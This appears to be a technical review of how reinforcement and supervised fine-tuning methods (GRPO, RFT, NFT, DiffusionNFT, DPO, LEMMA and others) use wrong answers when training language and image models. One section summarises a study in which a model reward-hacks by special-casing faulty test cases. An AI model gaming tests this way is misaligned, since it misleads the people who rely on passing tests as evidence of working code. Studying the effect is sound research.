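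Abdulsalam and colleagues think GRPO outperformed RFT because it compared correct and wrong answers to the same problem, which made it better at separating good moves from bad. They conclude that RFT didn't fall behind for lack of exploration, since it tried plenty of unusual moves.

Whether GRPO reliably developed shortcuts also depended on the first stage of training. It never did when the random chains contained few runs of consecutive contractions. Adding more contractions without arranging them in longer runs didn't help much.

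To see whether shortcuts also emerge in an ordinary language model, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. They replaced the names of operations such as AND and XOR with unfamiliar tokens so the model couldn't rely on what it had already learned. They first used SFT to train it to remove one gate at a time, then GRPO with a limit of 128 tokens. Each level had 40 test circuits. The SFT model solved 39 of the circuits that needed no shortcut, but rarely solved the harder ones even with 1,024 attempts. With 16 attempts, the GRPO model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits at the four harder levels, and every solution contained a valid macro.

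The model had learned more than fixed strings, since it correctly applied the two kinds of macro needed in training, with new variable names, in all 42 test circuits where they fitted. It also applied a related macro, which training had never required, in 7 of 9 circuits. It failed in all 11 circuits that needed a structurally different simplification. This part of the study had no RFT run, so it can't show that wrong answers were necessary.

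### Does the contrast with wrong answers explain the gap?

Abdulsalam and colleagues derive a simple rule for how GRPO treats a step that appears in some answers to a problem. Apart from a positive factor, the push on that step is

(share of correct answers containing it) − (share of wrong answers containing it)

GRPO therefore strengthens steps more common in successes and weakens steps more common in failures. RFT has no term for failures, and it copies a faulty step whenever an otherwise successful answer contains it. The paper gives this as the reason RFT kept so many spurious rewrites.

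A small example shows a gap in the explanation. Suppose a model writes eight answers, four of them correct, and a faulty step appears in two of the correct answers and all four wrong ones. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. The advantages for the faulty step sum to 2 − 4 = −2, so GRPO lowers its probability, as the paper predicts.

RFT also lowers the step's probability. The step appears in six of the eight answers, or 75%, but in only half of the accepted ones. If the sample is representative of the model's answers, SFT on the accepted ones moves the step's probability from 75% towards 50%. Repeating the process with fresh answers lowers it further. In this sample, one in three answers with the step is accepted, as are all the answers without it. If those rates stay the same and the model fits each round's accepted answers perfectly, the step's probability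 falls to 50%, then 25%, then 10%.

This holds for any numbers. The step's overall share is the average of its shares among correct and wrong answers, weighted by r and 1 − r. Its share among correct answers is therefore below its overall share exactly when the step is more common in wrong answers than in correct ones. On average, RFT weakens every step that GRPO weakens. Abdulsalam and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that ideal on-policy RFT follows the same direction as the policy gradient, and they attribute the difference to repeated training on small samples. They don't measure how such training would produce the spurious rewrites.

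The explanation depends on how often spurious rewrites occurred in correct and wrong answers to the same problems, which Abdulsalam and colleagues don't report. If the shares were similar, neither method would have reduced spurious rewrites much on average. If a spurious rewrite reliably produced the target letter, GRPO would even have made such rewrites more common, since the reward doesn't depend on whether the rewrite is valid.

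The explanation also requires something to make RFT depart from its average behaviour, and sampling answers in groups of four could do this. If the only correct answer in a group contains the faulty step, RFT raises the step's probability whatever the other three contain, whereas GRPO leaves it unchanged if all three wrong answers contain the step too. These chance effects cancel out over many small updates, but may not when the updates are large and the model changes between them.

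The sampling settings are another possible cause, unrelated to wrong answers. Abdulsalam and colleagues sampled from the five most probable tokens at a temperature of 0.8. At that temperature, a token with a 75% probability against a single alternative is sampled about 80% of the time. If the RFT loss used the model's ordinary probabilities, as is usual, training would strengthen common habits even when they didn't affect success. This effect largely cancels out in GRPO, which compares sampled answers with each other.

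RFT also trains on groups in which all four answers are correct, which GRPO skips. Such groups were probably common later in training, since 60% of the training problems were at the easiest level. To isolate the effect of wrong answers, one could run GRPO with the same groups and sampling settings but set every negative advantage to zero. If spurious rewrites then multiplied, the contrast with failures would likely be what limits them in ordinary GRPO. Abdulsalam and colleagues didn't include that run, so their results show that GRPO beat RFT in this task but leave the reason less clear.

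### Unwanted reasoning in accepted answers

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, give an example of a filter that removes bad answers but not the reasoning behind them. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass all the tests, the model had to write an exception for the faulty one instead of solving the problem properly. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring. A system prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests even this way, and 28% of its answers did.

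Azarbal and colleagues sampled ten answers to each problem and looked for an honest one. They used another model and a manual check to remove any remaining hacks, which left 146 honest answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on those answers but left out the prompt that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked more often than the original. When they kept the prompt in the training data, training on the same answers made hacking less common.

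The reasoning in the accepted answers probably accounts for much of this. In half of them the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it said it intended to pass the tests, and in 20% it noted that a test was wrong. In some, it considered a workaround before solving the problem honestly. SFT makes a behavior more frequent if it is more common in the training targets than in the model's current output, and without the encouraging prompt the model would presumably have written less about passing tests. Training made that reasoning more common, and on new problems it sometimes led to a hack.

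Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on the same answers. Hacking increased in GPT-4o and decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, both of which had hacked often before training. But in every model, leaving out the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. They found the effect only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't think it explains why leading models hack today.

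The result depends on changing the prompt, so it isn't a general failure of RFT. But self-training methods sometimes make this kind of change. STaR deletes its hints before training, which could teach a model to reason as if it already knew the answer. Negative feedback might help if the hacks contained even more talk of passing tests than the honest solutions. Azarbal and colleagues did train on hacks, but only as targets to imitate, and leaving out the prompt in that case produced the most hacking. They didn't train on the honest code without its reasoning, which would have shown whether the reasoning transferred the hacking habit.

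## Negative-aware Fine-Tuning: fitting wrong answers by maximum likelihood

Negative-aware Fine-Tuning (NFT) includes wrong answers in a supervised loss by fitting a second distribution to them. The formula for this distribution contains the probabilities of the model being trained, so fitting it to wrong answers changes the model. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University and NVIDIA, presented the method in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

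### Splitting the old model in two

Take one question, and call the model that wrote the answers the old model. A share r of its answers are correct, so its distribution is a mixture:

p_old(answer) = r × p_correct(answer) + (1 − r) × p_wrong(answer)

Here p_correct is the distribution of its correct answers alone, and p_wrong is the distribution of its wrong ones. NFT has the same goal as RFT, a new model that matches p_correct, but it also approaches p_correct through the wrong answers. Solving the equation for p_wrong, and then writing the new model's probability p_new where p_correct stood, gives

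implied p_wrong(answer) = (p_old(answer) − r × p_new(answer)) / (1 − r)

Chen and colleagues call this the implicit negative policy. It has no network of its own. NFT records p_old while sampling and computes r by counting correct answers, so training can change only p_new. It adjusts p_new to make the sampled wrong answers as probable as possible under the formula, which is ordinary maximum likelihood.

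Suppose r = 0.25, with one possible correct answer and two possible mistakes. The last two columns show a new model partway through training.

| Answer | p_old | p_correct | p_wrong | p_new | Implied p_wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Common mistake | 0.45 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Rarer mistake | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The implied distribution started equal to p_old and has moved part of the way towards p_wrong. It can reach p_wrong only if the new model gives the correct answer a probability of 1.

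### A loss with a floor

The loss is simpler in terms of the likelihood ratio R, which here is p_new/p_old. Dividing by p_old doesn't affect training, because p_old is fixed. For a whole answer,

- if it is correct, loss = −log R
- if it is wrong, loss = −log[(1 − rR)/(1 − r)]

The loss on a correct answer is the SFT loss minus a constant. The table shows the loss on a wrong answer when r = 0.25, next to the reversed SFT loss.

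| R | Implied ratio, (1 − 0.25R)/0.75 | NFT loss | Reversed SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | −0.29 | −∞ |
| 0.8 | 1.07 | −0.06 | −0.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.93 | +0.07 | +0.18 |
| 2 | 0.67 | +0.41 | +0.69 |
| 4 | 0 | +∞ | +1.39 |

Both losses fall as the wrong answer becomes less probable, but NFT's never goes below −0.29. Its gradient with respect to the answer's log-probability is rR/(1 − rR), which is 0.33 at R = 1 and only 0.026 at R = 0.1. A mistake that the model has almost stopped making therefore has little further effect on training, even if it keeps appearing in stored data. With the reversed loss, the gradient is always 1.

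At the other end, the loss becomes infinite at R = 4, which is 1/r. A model that wrote only correct answers, in the same proportions as before, would make each of them four times as probable, so no answer should gain more than that. Beyond R = 4, the implied probability would be negative.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising the loss on wrong answers alone makes p_new equal to p_correct. In principle, a model could therefore learn to write only correct answers from a dataset of wrong answers. This works because maximum likelihood makes the implied distribution match p_wrong, and only one p_new does that when r is strictly between 0 and 1.

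This fails with few samples. If the samples in the example had included only the common mistake, the loss would be just as low if all of that mistake's probability went to the rarer mistake as if it went to the correct answer. NFT therefore also trains on correct answers, which show the model where the probability should go. The same loss works for graded rewards between 0 and 1. An answer with a reward of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a correct answer and 0.3 of a wrong one.

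### From whole answers to tokens

The loss on whole answers is hard to use because R changes so quickly. If 140 tokens of a wrong answer each become 1% more probable, R for the whole answer passes 4 and the logarithm no longer exists. Chen and colleagues therefore treat every token as a separate decision and add up the losses:

- for a token in a correct answer, loss = −w × log R
- for a token in a wrong answer, loss = −w × log max[(1 − rR)/(1 − r), ε]

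R is now the likelihood ratio of a single token, w is a weight for the question, and ε is a lower limit on the implied ratio.

This is an approximation, because the mixture equation holds for a token only if it uses the success rate at that point in the answer. A model might solve a question 25% of the time overall but 80% of the time once it has found the right first step. The loss uses 25% for every token, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The loss is still reasonable, since on average it favours tokens that lead to success more often than their alternatives do.

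When a token's implied ratio gets close to zero or below it, NFT replaces the ratio with a limit, ε. It computes the gradient as if it had only added a constant to the ratio, so training still lowers the token's probability. Without the limit, the gradient would become extremely large as R approached 1/r. Chen and colleagues set ε to 1.

They considered three choices for w. One gives every question a weight of 1, and the other two, 1 − r and √((1 − r)/r), give harder questions more weight.

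If all the answers to a question are wrong, then r = 0 and the implied ratio equals 1 whatever the model does, so the model can't learn from them. If all are correct, the formula divides by zero. NFT drops both kinds of question, so it can learn from a mistake only when the model has also found a correct answer to the same question. GRPO has the same limitation.

### Why the update matches GRPO's

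On fresh samples, R = 1, so the size of a wrong token's negative weight, rR/(1 − rR), simplifies to r/(1 − r). If two of eight answers are correct, r = 0.25, so each correct answer has a weight of +1 and each wrong one has a weight of −1/3. The group's weights add up to 2 − 6/3 = 0, as they do in GRPO.

Choosing w = √((1 − r)/r) = 1.73 turns these weights into +1.73 and −0.58, which are exactly the GRPO advantages for the same group. Choosing w = 1 − r gives +0.75 and −0.25, the rewards minus their mean. Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, uses these weights. Chen and colleagues prove that the gradients are equal in general when R = 1 and ε is at most 1.

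They take this as a partial justification of GRPO's formula, which its inventors introduced as a practical technique. The derivation explains why GRPO subtracts the mean, because the mixture equation fixes how much a wrong answer counts relative to a correct one. The division by the standard deviation comes entirely from the choice of w, so the derivation doesn't explain it.

The choice of w also determines how much each question counts. With w = 1, the average update for a question on fresh samples is ∇r/(1 − r), so a question with r = 0.9 counts ten times as much as it would under REINFORCE. With w = 1 − r, the average is ∇r, the REINFORCE update. With the GRPO weight, NFT optimizes the arcsine objective that Davis and Recht derived for GRPO. In the experiments, the two weights that depend on r performed about equally well, and both beat w = 1, perhaps because w = 1 gives so much weight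 to questions the model can already answer.

NFT and GRPO differ when R is not 1. The table gives the weight on a token's ∇log p for r = 0.25, using the GRPO question weight, ε = 1, and a GRPO clipping range of 0.8 to 1.28.

| R | Correct, NFT | Correct, GRPO | Wrong, NFT | Wrong, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.73 | +0.87 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +1.73 | +1.56 | −0.50 | −0.52 |
| 1 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
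| 1.2 | +1.73 | +2.08 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1.5 | +1.73 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

For correct answers, NFT is SFT with a weight on each question, and it keeps raising a token's probability no matter how much it has already risen. GRPO raises the probability faster, then stops abruptly. For wrong answers, GRPO stops lowering a token's probability once it has fallen by a fifth, while NFT keeps lowering it, but more weakly.

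With ε = 1, the two methods are identical for any token in a wrong answer that has become more probable. The implied ratio is below 1 whenever R is above 1, so the limit always applies to these tokens and replaces the likelihood gradient with the policy gradient. Strict maximum likelihood would need ε close to zero. Chen and colleagues tried smaller values and found that performance got worse as ε approached zero, which they attribute to penalising mistakes too heavily. The version that worked best is therefore further from the supervised derivation than the method's name suggests.

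### Results on 7B and 32B models

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics questions with integer answers. In each round, the current model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 questions, and the researchers split these 8,192 answers across 16 updates. A run had 320 rounds, or just over 5,000 updates. The smaller model used 64 high-end graphics processors, and the larger used 128 to 256.

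The main reinforcement learning baseline was DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that had achieved state-of-the-art results on AIME for 32B models. DAPO discards questions whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples more questions to fill the batch. It also lets probabilities rise further before clipping. Chen and colleagues built NFT on DAPO's code and kept most of its settings. For RFT, they used the NFT code with the loss on wrong answers set to zero.

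| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 | Olympiad | Minerva | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 13.3 | 5.5 | 45.8 | 69.0 | 34.7 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| 7B, RFT | 33.7 | 13.4 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 44.3 | 38.6 | 48.3 |
| 7B, GRPO | 30.2 | 17.1 | 79.5 | 80.4 | 51.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 |
| 7B, Dr. GRPO | 31.8 | 15.7 | 80.2 | 83.4 | 49.6 | 38.2 | 49.8 |
| 7B, DAPO | 33.1 | 18.7 | 85.0 | 81.6 | 49.9 | 39.3 | 51.2 |
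| 7B, NFT | 32.0 | 18.3 | 88.5 | 83.2 | 47.3 | 40.8 | 51.7 |
| 32B, none | 4.1 | 1.0 | 45.0 | 68.6 | 31.1 | 27.9 | 29.6 |
| 32B, RFT | 29.9 | 19.1 | 92.4 | 86.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 52.8 |
| 32B, DAPO | 44.1 | 33.4 | 90.9 | 89.2 | 54.1 | 47.5 | 59.9 |
| 32B, NFT | 37.8 | 31.5 | 93.8 | 88.4 | 55.0 | 48.9 | 59.2 |

NFT beat RFT by 3.4 points at 7B and 6.4 at 32B. NFT and DAPO seem roughly tied at both sizes. NFT led by half a point at 7B, and DAPO led by 0.7 points at 32B, mainly because of AIME 2024. The paper highlights scores within 1% of the best as equally good, though NVIDIA's project page describes NFT as outperforming leading reinforcement learning algorithms at 7B. NFT's lead over GRPO is larger, at 2.2 points, but GRPO lacked DAPO's way of refilling batches, and DAPO beat it by almost as much. To compensate, Chen and colleagues trained GRPO for more than 580 rounds, which made the training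 time about the same.

RFT's entropy tended to fall during training at both sizes, whereas NFT's and DAPO's rose. Chen and colleagues suggest that the greater variety helped NFT find better solutions. They don't test this separately, for instance by keeping RFT's entropy up in some other way.

By their estimate, learning from correct answers accounted for 80% of the best 32B model's gain, and learning from wrong answers accounted for the other 20%. This roughly matches the averages in the table, where RFT gained 23.2 points, or 77% of DAPO's 30.3. At 7B, RFT achieved 83% of NFT's gain.

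Chen and colleagues also conclude that wrong answers matter more for larger models, because the gap between RFT and NFT widened faster at 32B. That is possible, but the models differed in more than size. The 7B model was specialised for mathematics and limited to about 4,000 tokens, including the question, while the 32B model was a general one with a limit of about 16,000. The share of the total gain that came from wrong answers rose only from 17% at 7B to 22% at 32B.

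### What the comparison proves

Chen and colleagues conclude that supervised learning lagged behind reinforcement learning mostly because it couldn't use negative feedback. Their main evidence is the gap between RFT and NFT, but this comparison appears flawed because NFT used the question weight w = 1 − r while RFT used w = 1, and the team's own tests favoured weights that emphasise hard questions.

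The flaw is less serious than it looks, because on fresh samples RFT with w = 1 and NFT with w = 1 − r both have an average update of ∇r. The two runs therefore gave each question about the same importance at the start of every round. Giving RFT a weight of 1 − r as well would have made it weight hard questions more heavily than NFT did. That run would still be useful as a stronger baseline, and it might reduce the 20% that Chen and colleagues credit to wrong answers.

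The old model's correct answers are the ideal target for both RFT and NFT, so with unlimited data the two methods would produce the same model. If their average updates also agree at the start of each round, NFT's advantage must come from using limited data better, through less noisy updates and perhaps through steadier behaviour over the 16 updates between rounds of sampling.

The tie with DAPO proves less than it seems to, because the two methods were likely to perform similarly. They used the same questions, verifier, filtering and code, and their gradients at the start of each round differed only by a question weight. A comparison on old samples would be more informative because the two updates differ more there, but Chen and colleagues didn't vary how long the model trained on each batch.

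The equal gradients can also be read as showing that NFT is reinforcement learning derived in an unusual way. Yu and colleagues' survey lists NFT as a supervised fine-tuning method, under data augmentation. But when several of NFT's inventors extended it to image models, they called the result a new kind of online reinforcement learning, and verl-omni's *DiffusionNFT* (2026), the documentation of an open-source training library, uses the same label. If "supervised" describes only the loss, the derivation on whole answers is supervised because it fits every answer by maximum likelihood, while the token version with ε = 1 is only partly supervised.

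The evidence is also narrow. Both models are from the Qwen family, whose mathematics results may not carry over to other models, and all six tests are in mathematics. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) gives a reason to expect different results elsewhere, since training only on wrong answers produced clear gains where the model was already strong in the subject and no noticeable improvement where it was weak. No outside group appears to have published a replication of NFT on ordinary language models, and most independent tests of the idea have used its version for images.

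### DiffusionNFT

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step, a network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which each value in the image should change. During training, the network receives a mixture of a finished image and noise and learns to predict the velocity between them. Policy gradients are hard to apply here because calculating the exact probability of a finished image takes a lot of computation. Earlier methods such as FlowGRPO avoided this calculation by treating each noise-removing step as a separate random decision.

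Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, applied the idea behind NFT to the velocities instead. For a good image, the loss fits

v_old + β × (v_new − v_old)

to the image's velocity, and for a bad image it fits

v_old − β × (v_new − v_old)

where v_old and v_new are the predictions of the old model and the model in training, and β is a setting. The expression for bad images is the mirror image of the one for good images. Suppose β = 1, the old model predicts a velocity of 1.0 at some point, and a bad image has a velocity of 1.4 there. The mirrored prediction equals 1.4 when v_new is 0.6, so training moves the new model as far to the other side of the old one. Images with intermediate scores contribute to both parts.

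The optimum differs from NFT's. The model's ideal target is a step from the old prediction in the direction of the good images, rather than the distribution of good images itself, and a smaller β makes the step longer. The loss uses only finished images and their scores, so any sampling procedure can produce the images.

Zheng and colleagues used DiffusionNFT to train the 2.5-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. The score rose from 0.24 to 0.98 within about 1,000 steps, while FlowGRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. Across four tasks, DiffusionNFT reached comparable scores 3 to 25 times faster than FlowGRPO.

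Negative feedback mattered far more for image models than it had for language models. When Zheng and colleagues removed the loss on bad images, rewards collapsed almost at once. Purely on-policy training improved quickly but then collapsed too. They avoided this by updating the model that generates the images gradually toward the one being trained.

Other groups have confirmed that DiffusionNFT raises the score it trains on, but it sometimes makes the images worse in other ways. In *GuidanceNFT*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model to render requested words. Its score on that task rose from 0.11 to 0.97, but its GenEval score fell from 0.28 to 0.04 because it drew the words and left out the rest of the scene. *GARDO* (2025) reports that training on GenEval similarly lowered scores on measures of image quality that weren't part of the reward. In *ReNFT* (2026), continued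 training cut the variety among images for the same prompt by about half, from 0.242 to 0.119 on one task and from 0.339 to 0.149 on another.

Liu and colleagues also found that DiffusionNFT collapsed when they generated the training images with guidance. Many image models use guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference, so that the image follows the prompt more closely. Because of the mixture equation, the mirrored predictions are correct only if v_old is the average velocity of the images that the model actually produced, and with guidance it isn't. The error adds an unwanted term that can turn the update in the wrong direction or even reverse it. When Liu and colleagues trained an extra network to estimate the true average, the GenEval reward rose steadily.

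NFT for language models depends on a similar condition, that p_old is the distribution that produced the answers. Chen and colleagues met this condition by sampling at a temperature of 1. Someone who sampled at 0.6 but used the model's ordinary probabilities in the formula would be splitting a distribution that did not generate the data.

Besides guidance, instability has another suspected cause. *DiffusionART* (2026) traces it to a harmful force in the loss, which training on good and bad images together only partly cancels. According to the paper, the slowly updated copy of the model helps because it pulls the model back, not because it supplies older data. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) splits the loss into a pull towards highly rewarded images and an anchor to the old model, and treats the whole loss as an approximation to a standard form of reinforcement learning.

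*π-StepNFT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, and raised one model's average success rate on a set of simulated tasks from 57.6% to 92.0%. Memory becomes a problem for very large models. NFT for language needs only one stored number per token from the old model, but DiffusionNFT compares the new model with the old one on freshly noised images, so the old network has to stay available. *UniVOE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found keeping the old network infeasible for a video editor with 23 billion parameters and used a method that doesn't need it.

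Liu and colleagues ran the closest thing to an outside test on text, applying DiffusionNFT to a Qwen-based model that writes by removing noise from a whole passage. The table shows each method's percentage score on GSM8K at its best checkpoint from the first 500 updates.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 67.3 |
| DiffusionNFT | 41.7 | 67.0 |
| DiffusionNFT with the correction | 43.0 | 68.6 |

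Each figure has a standard error of about one point. DiffusionNFT made single answers somewhat more reliable but did not raise the chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and its accuracy dropped sharply with further training. This model has guidance built in, so the failure may be only weak evidence about NFT on models that write one token at a time.

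## Other ways to put wrong answers into a supervised loss

Other methods use wrong answers more directly than Negative-aware Fine-Tuning (NFT) does. A developer can penalise a wrong answer, pair it with a correct one, label it, correct it, imitate it or use it as context. These methods all have the same difficulty, because most tokens in a wrong answer are usually fine and the verifier's mark doesn't show which ones aren't.

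### Unlikelihood training

Reversing the SFT loss is dangerous because it pushes hardest on tokens that are already improbable. Unlikelihood training, which dates from *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), uses a different penalty:

loss = −log(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the unwanted token. This loss falls to zero as p does, so it has a floor. Its push on the token's logit is equal to p. A token with a probability of 1% gets a push of 0.01, compared with 0.99 from the reversed loss.

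Unlikelihood training was originally meant to stop models from repeating themselves. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) describes the basic version, which penalises tokens that have already appeared in the text, except the correct next token. Another version samples a continuation from the model, penalises the tokens in repeated phrases, and alternates these updates with ordinary likelihood updates. *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023) adds the penalty to the likelihood loss, with a weight that depends on the task.

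A program can easily find repeated phrases, but finding the mistake in a wrong solution is much harder. Penalising the whole solution as a unit does almost nothing. If it has 300 tokens with a typical probability of 0.9, its total probability is about 2 in 100 trillion, so 1 − p is practically 1 and the gradient vanishes. (NFT's loss on a wrong answer has the same form but puts rR in place of p, which starts at the success rate r.)

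Penalising every token separately causes the opposite problem. Tokens that any solution would contain, such as commas and spaces, have probabilities close to 1, so they are penalised most. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Negative Self-Distillation* that the loss on such tokens grows without limit and can damage the model's basic command of language.

### Pairing it with a correct answer

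Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same question. With a correct and a wrong answer, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [log R(correct) − log R(wrong)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) and β is a setting. R is the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a frozen reference model, usually the starting model. Both ratios start at 1, which gives a loss of 0.69. Training raises the correct answer and lowers the wrong one with equal weight, and that weight shrinks as the two move apart.

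The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while the correct answer becomes less probable. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the correct answer by 2 and that of the wrong answer by 10. With β = 0.1, the loss drops to 0.37, although the correct answer is now 14% as probable as before. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, which may also be wrong.

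DPO can lower the probability of the correct answer along with that of the wrong one when their gradients overlap, a problem that *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* found in preference training. Write g for the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability and h for that of the wrong answer's. A small DPO step changes the correct answer's log-probability in proportion to g·g − g·h. If g has length 1, h has length 3 and the angle between them is 60 degrees, this is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The corresponding value for the wrong answer is g·h − h·h = 1.5 − 9 = −7.5, so both log-probabilities fall while the gap between them widens. Adding the SFT loss on the correct answer counteracts this, because that loss rises whenever the correct answer's probability falls.

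A single round of DPO trains on stored answers. In iterated DPO, the updated model writes new answers after each round, the verifier marks them, and the developer builds new pairs and usually makes the latest model the new reference. This keeps the pairs close to the model's current mistakes. But a question whose answers are all wrong provides no pair, so DPO, like GRPO and NFT, gets no training signal from it.

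Di, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* that the choice of wrong answer also matters. They used GRPO to train a separate model to write convincing wrong solutions. The reward was highest for solutions that followed the required format and reached a wrong result but still scored highly with a network trained to judge reasoning. In one example, that network scored the convincing wrong solution 3.34, the correct solution 3.21 and an ordinary wrong solution −3.13.

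Di and colleagues paired the convincing wrong solutions with correct ones from the model they wanted to improve. DPO on these pairs raised the average score on seven tests for all three models they tried, which had already been through reinforcement learning. The gain was 2.03% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Pairs with ordinary wrong answers did not consistently improve on the results of reinforcement learning alone. This is consistent with the DPO loss, which gives little weight to pairs that the model already separates easily. Setlur and colleagues likewise saw no benefit from DPO on whole solutions, but they did see one when they cut the wrong solutions off at the faulty step.

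### Labelling right and wrong answers

A developer can also train on all the answers with ordinary SFT but add a tag to each question, such as "correct" or "incorrect", to label its answer. The loss is −log p(answer | question, tag), and when the model is used, the prompt always contains the "correct" tag. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) describes a broader family of such methods, in which the tag can be any feedback and the prompt asks for an answer that would earn good feedback.

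With unlimited data, tagging has the same target as RFT, because under the "correct" tag the model fits only the old model's correct answers. The wrong answers can affect what it writes under that tag only because the two tags share parameters. They may help the model tell good solutions from bad ones, but their term in the loss doesn't directly lower the probability of any mistake. Hübotter and colleagues note that these methods also don't identify which parts of a wrong answer are mistaken.

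Labeling wrong answers can fail badly if the model learns to write the labels too. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on clean code mixed with insecure code surrounded by warnings such as "DO NOT USE". On new requests, the trained model wrote insecure code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% after training on insecure code without warnings and 16.7% before any fine-tuning. The model trained with warnings included one in every output.

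The model reproduced both the warnings and the insecure code, evidently because it had learned that they go together. Tagged training avoids some of this risk by putting the tag in the prompt, outside the loss, so the model doesn't learn to write "incorrect" itself. It also uses the opposite tag in the prompt at test time, whereas Enkhbayar tested the model on plain requests. General instructions to write secure code had no effect, but telling the model that its training might be compromised reduced the rate to 0%, so a prompt could still stop the behaviour.

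The percentages are consistent with a test of about 30 requests per condition, which is too few to rule out that the warnings lowered the rate by 20 points. The experiment does show that a warning in the training text provides little protection.

Labels that rely on ordinary negation may also be weak because models often answer a negated question as if it were not negated. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the plain question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Models did this more often when they were confident in their original answer. A tag the model has seen on thousands of contrasting examples should be safer than the word "not".

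### Turning mistakes into corrections

A wrong solution can serve as the first part of a training example that ends in the right answer. *LEMMA* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) cuts a wrong solution off after its first faulty step, adds a sentence that points out the mistake, and continues to the right answer, either by repairing the step or by starting again with a different approach. The model trains on the whole text with the ordinary SFT loss, so that it learns to detect and correct mistakes while it writes.

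GPT-4o, a much stronger model, did most of the writing. It located the first faulty step, wrote the corrections, and invented further mistakes of the types that the smaller model tended to make. Sampling at a higher temperature would also have given more varied mistakes, but Pan and colleagues found that it produced nonsense the model wouldn't normally write. They kept the corrections that ended in the right answer, about 89,000. The table shows LLaMA3-8B's percentage scores on two mathematics tests after training on different data from the same questions.

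| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own correct solutions (RFT) | 67.3 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o's solutions, without mistakes | 72.1 | 31.8 |
| Corrections of the model's own mistakes | 74.3 | 32.1 |
| Corrections of its own and GPT-4o's invented mistakes | 79.2 | 38.3 |
| The same, without cutting at the first faulty step | 69.4 | 22.8 |

All but the last of these datasets had roughly 86,000 to 90,000 examples. Pan and colleagues attribute RFT's poor results to its neglect of failures, but plain solutions from GPT-4o account for 10.7 of the 17.2 points by which the full method beat RFT on MATH. Training on corrections of the model's own mistakes scored only 0.3 points higher than training on those plain solutions, and most of the remaining gain came with the invented mistakes. The experiment is therefore good evidence for training on corrections but weak evidence for self-improvement.

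The last row shows the method's main danger, which is that without the cut, SFT raises the probability of many more tokens from faulty steps. A developer could leave the faulty step in the context but exclude it from the loss, as Slinko and colleagues do. A model could also do without GPT-4o by joining the start of its own wrong answer to one of its correct answers, but only on questions it sometimes gets right.

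### Imitating wrong answers unchanged

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate wrong solutions without changing or labelling them. They had the reasoning model Qwen3-8B write solutions to mathematics questions, then sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was right. They fine-tuned five other models on either the correct or the wrong solutions, in equal numbers. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-7B.

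| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning | Other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| Correct solutions | 53.5 | 51.4 | 51.0 |
| Wrong solutions | 53.5 | 66.2 | 55.4 |

Training on wrong solutions improved this model's mathematics as much as training on correct ones did, and improved its results in other subjects far more. Averaged over all five models, training on wrong solutions gave scores 12.0 points higher on general reasoning and 4.1 points higher on the other tests than training on correct ones. A second experiment used training questions from the general-knowledge exam MMLU. Wrong solutions again did better outside the training subject, but by only 2.0 points in mathematics and 1.4 on the other tests. Correct solutions did better on general reasoning for four of the five models.

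Tian and colleagues think wrong solutions help because they are more varied, which slows overfitting and leaves the model with higher entropy. They also point out that many of the solutions contain sound reasoning, and their classification of the errors suggests that this second reason may matter more. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro assign each wrong mathematics solution to a category. Of 3,660 solutions, only 27 had calculation errors and 195 had logical errors, while 2,599 fell under "Evaluation System".

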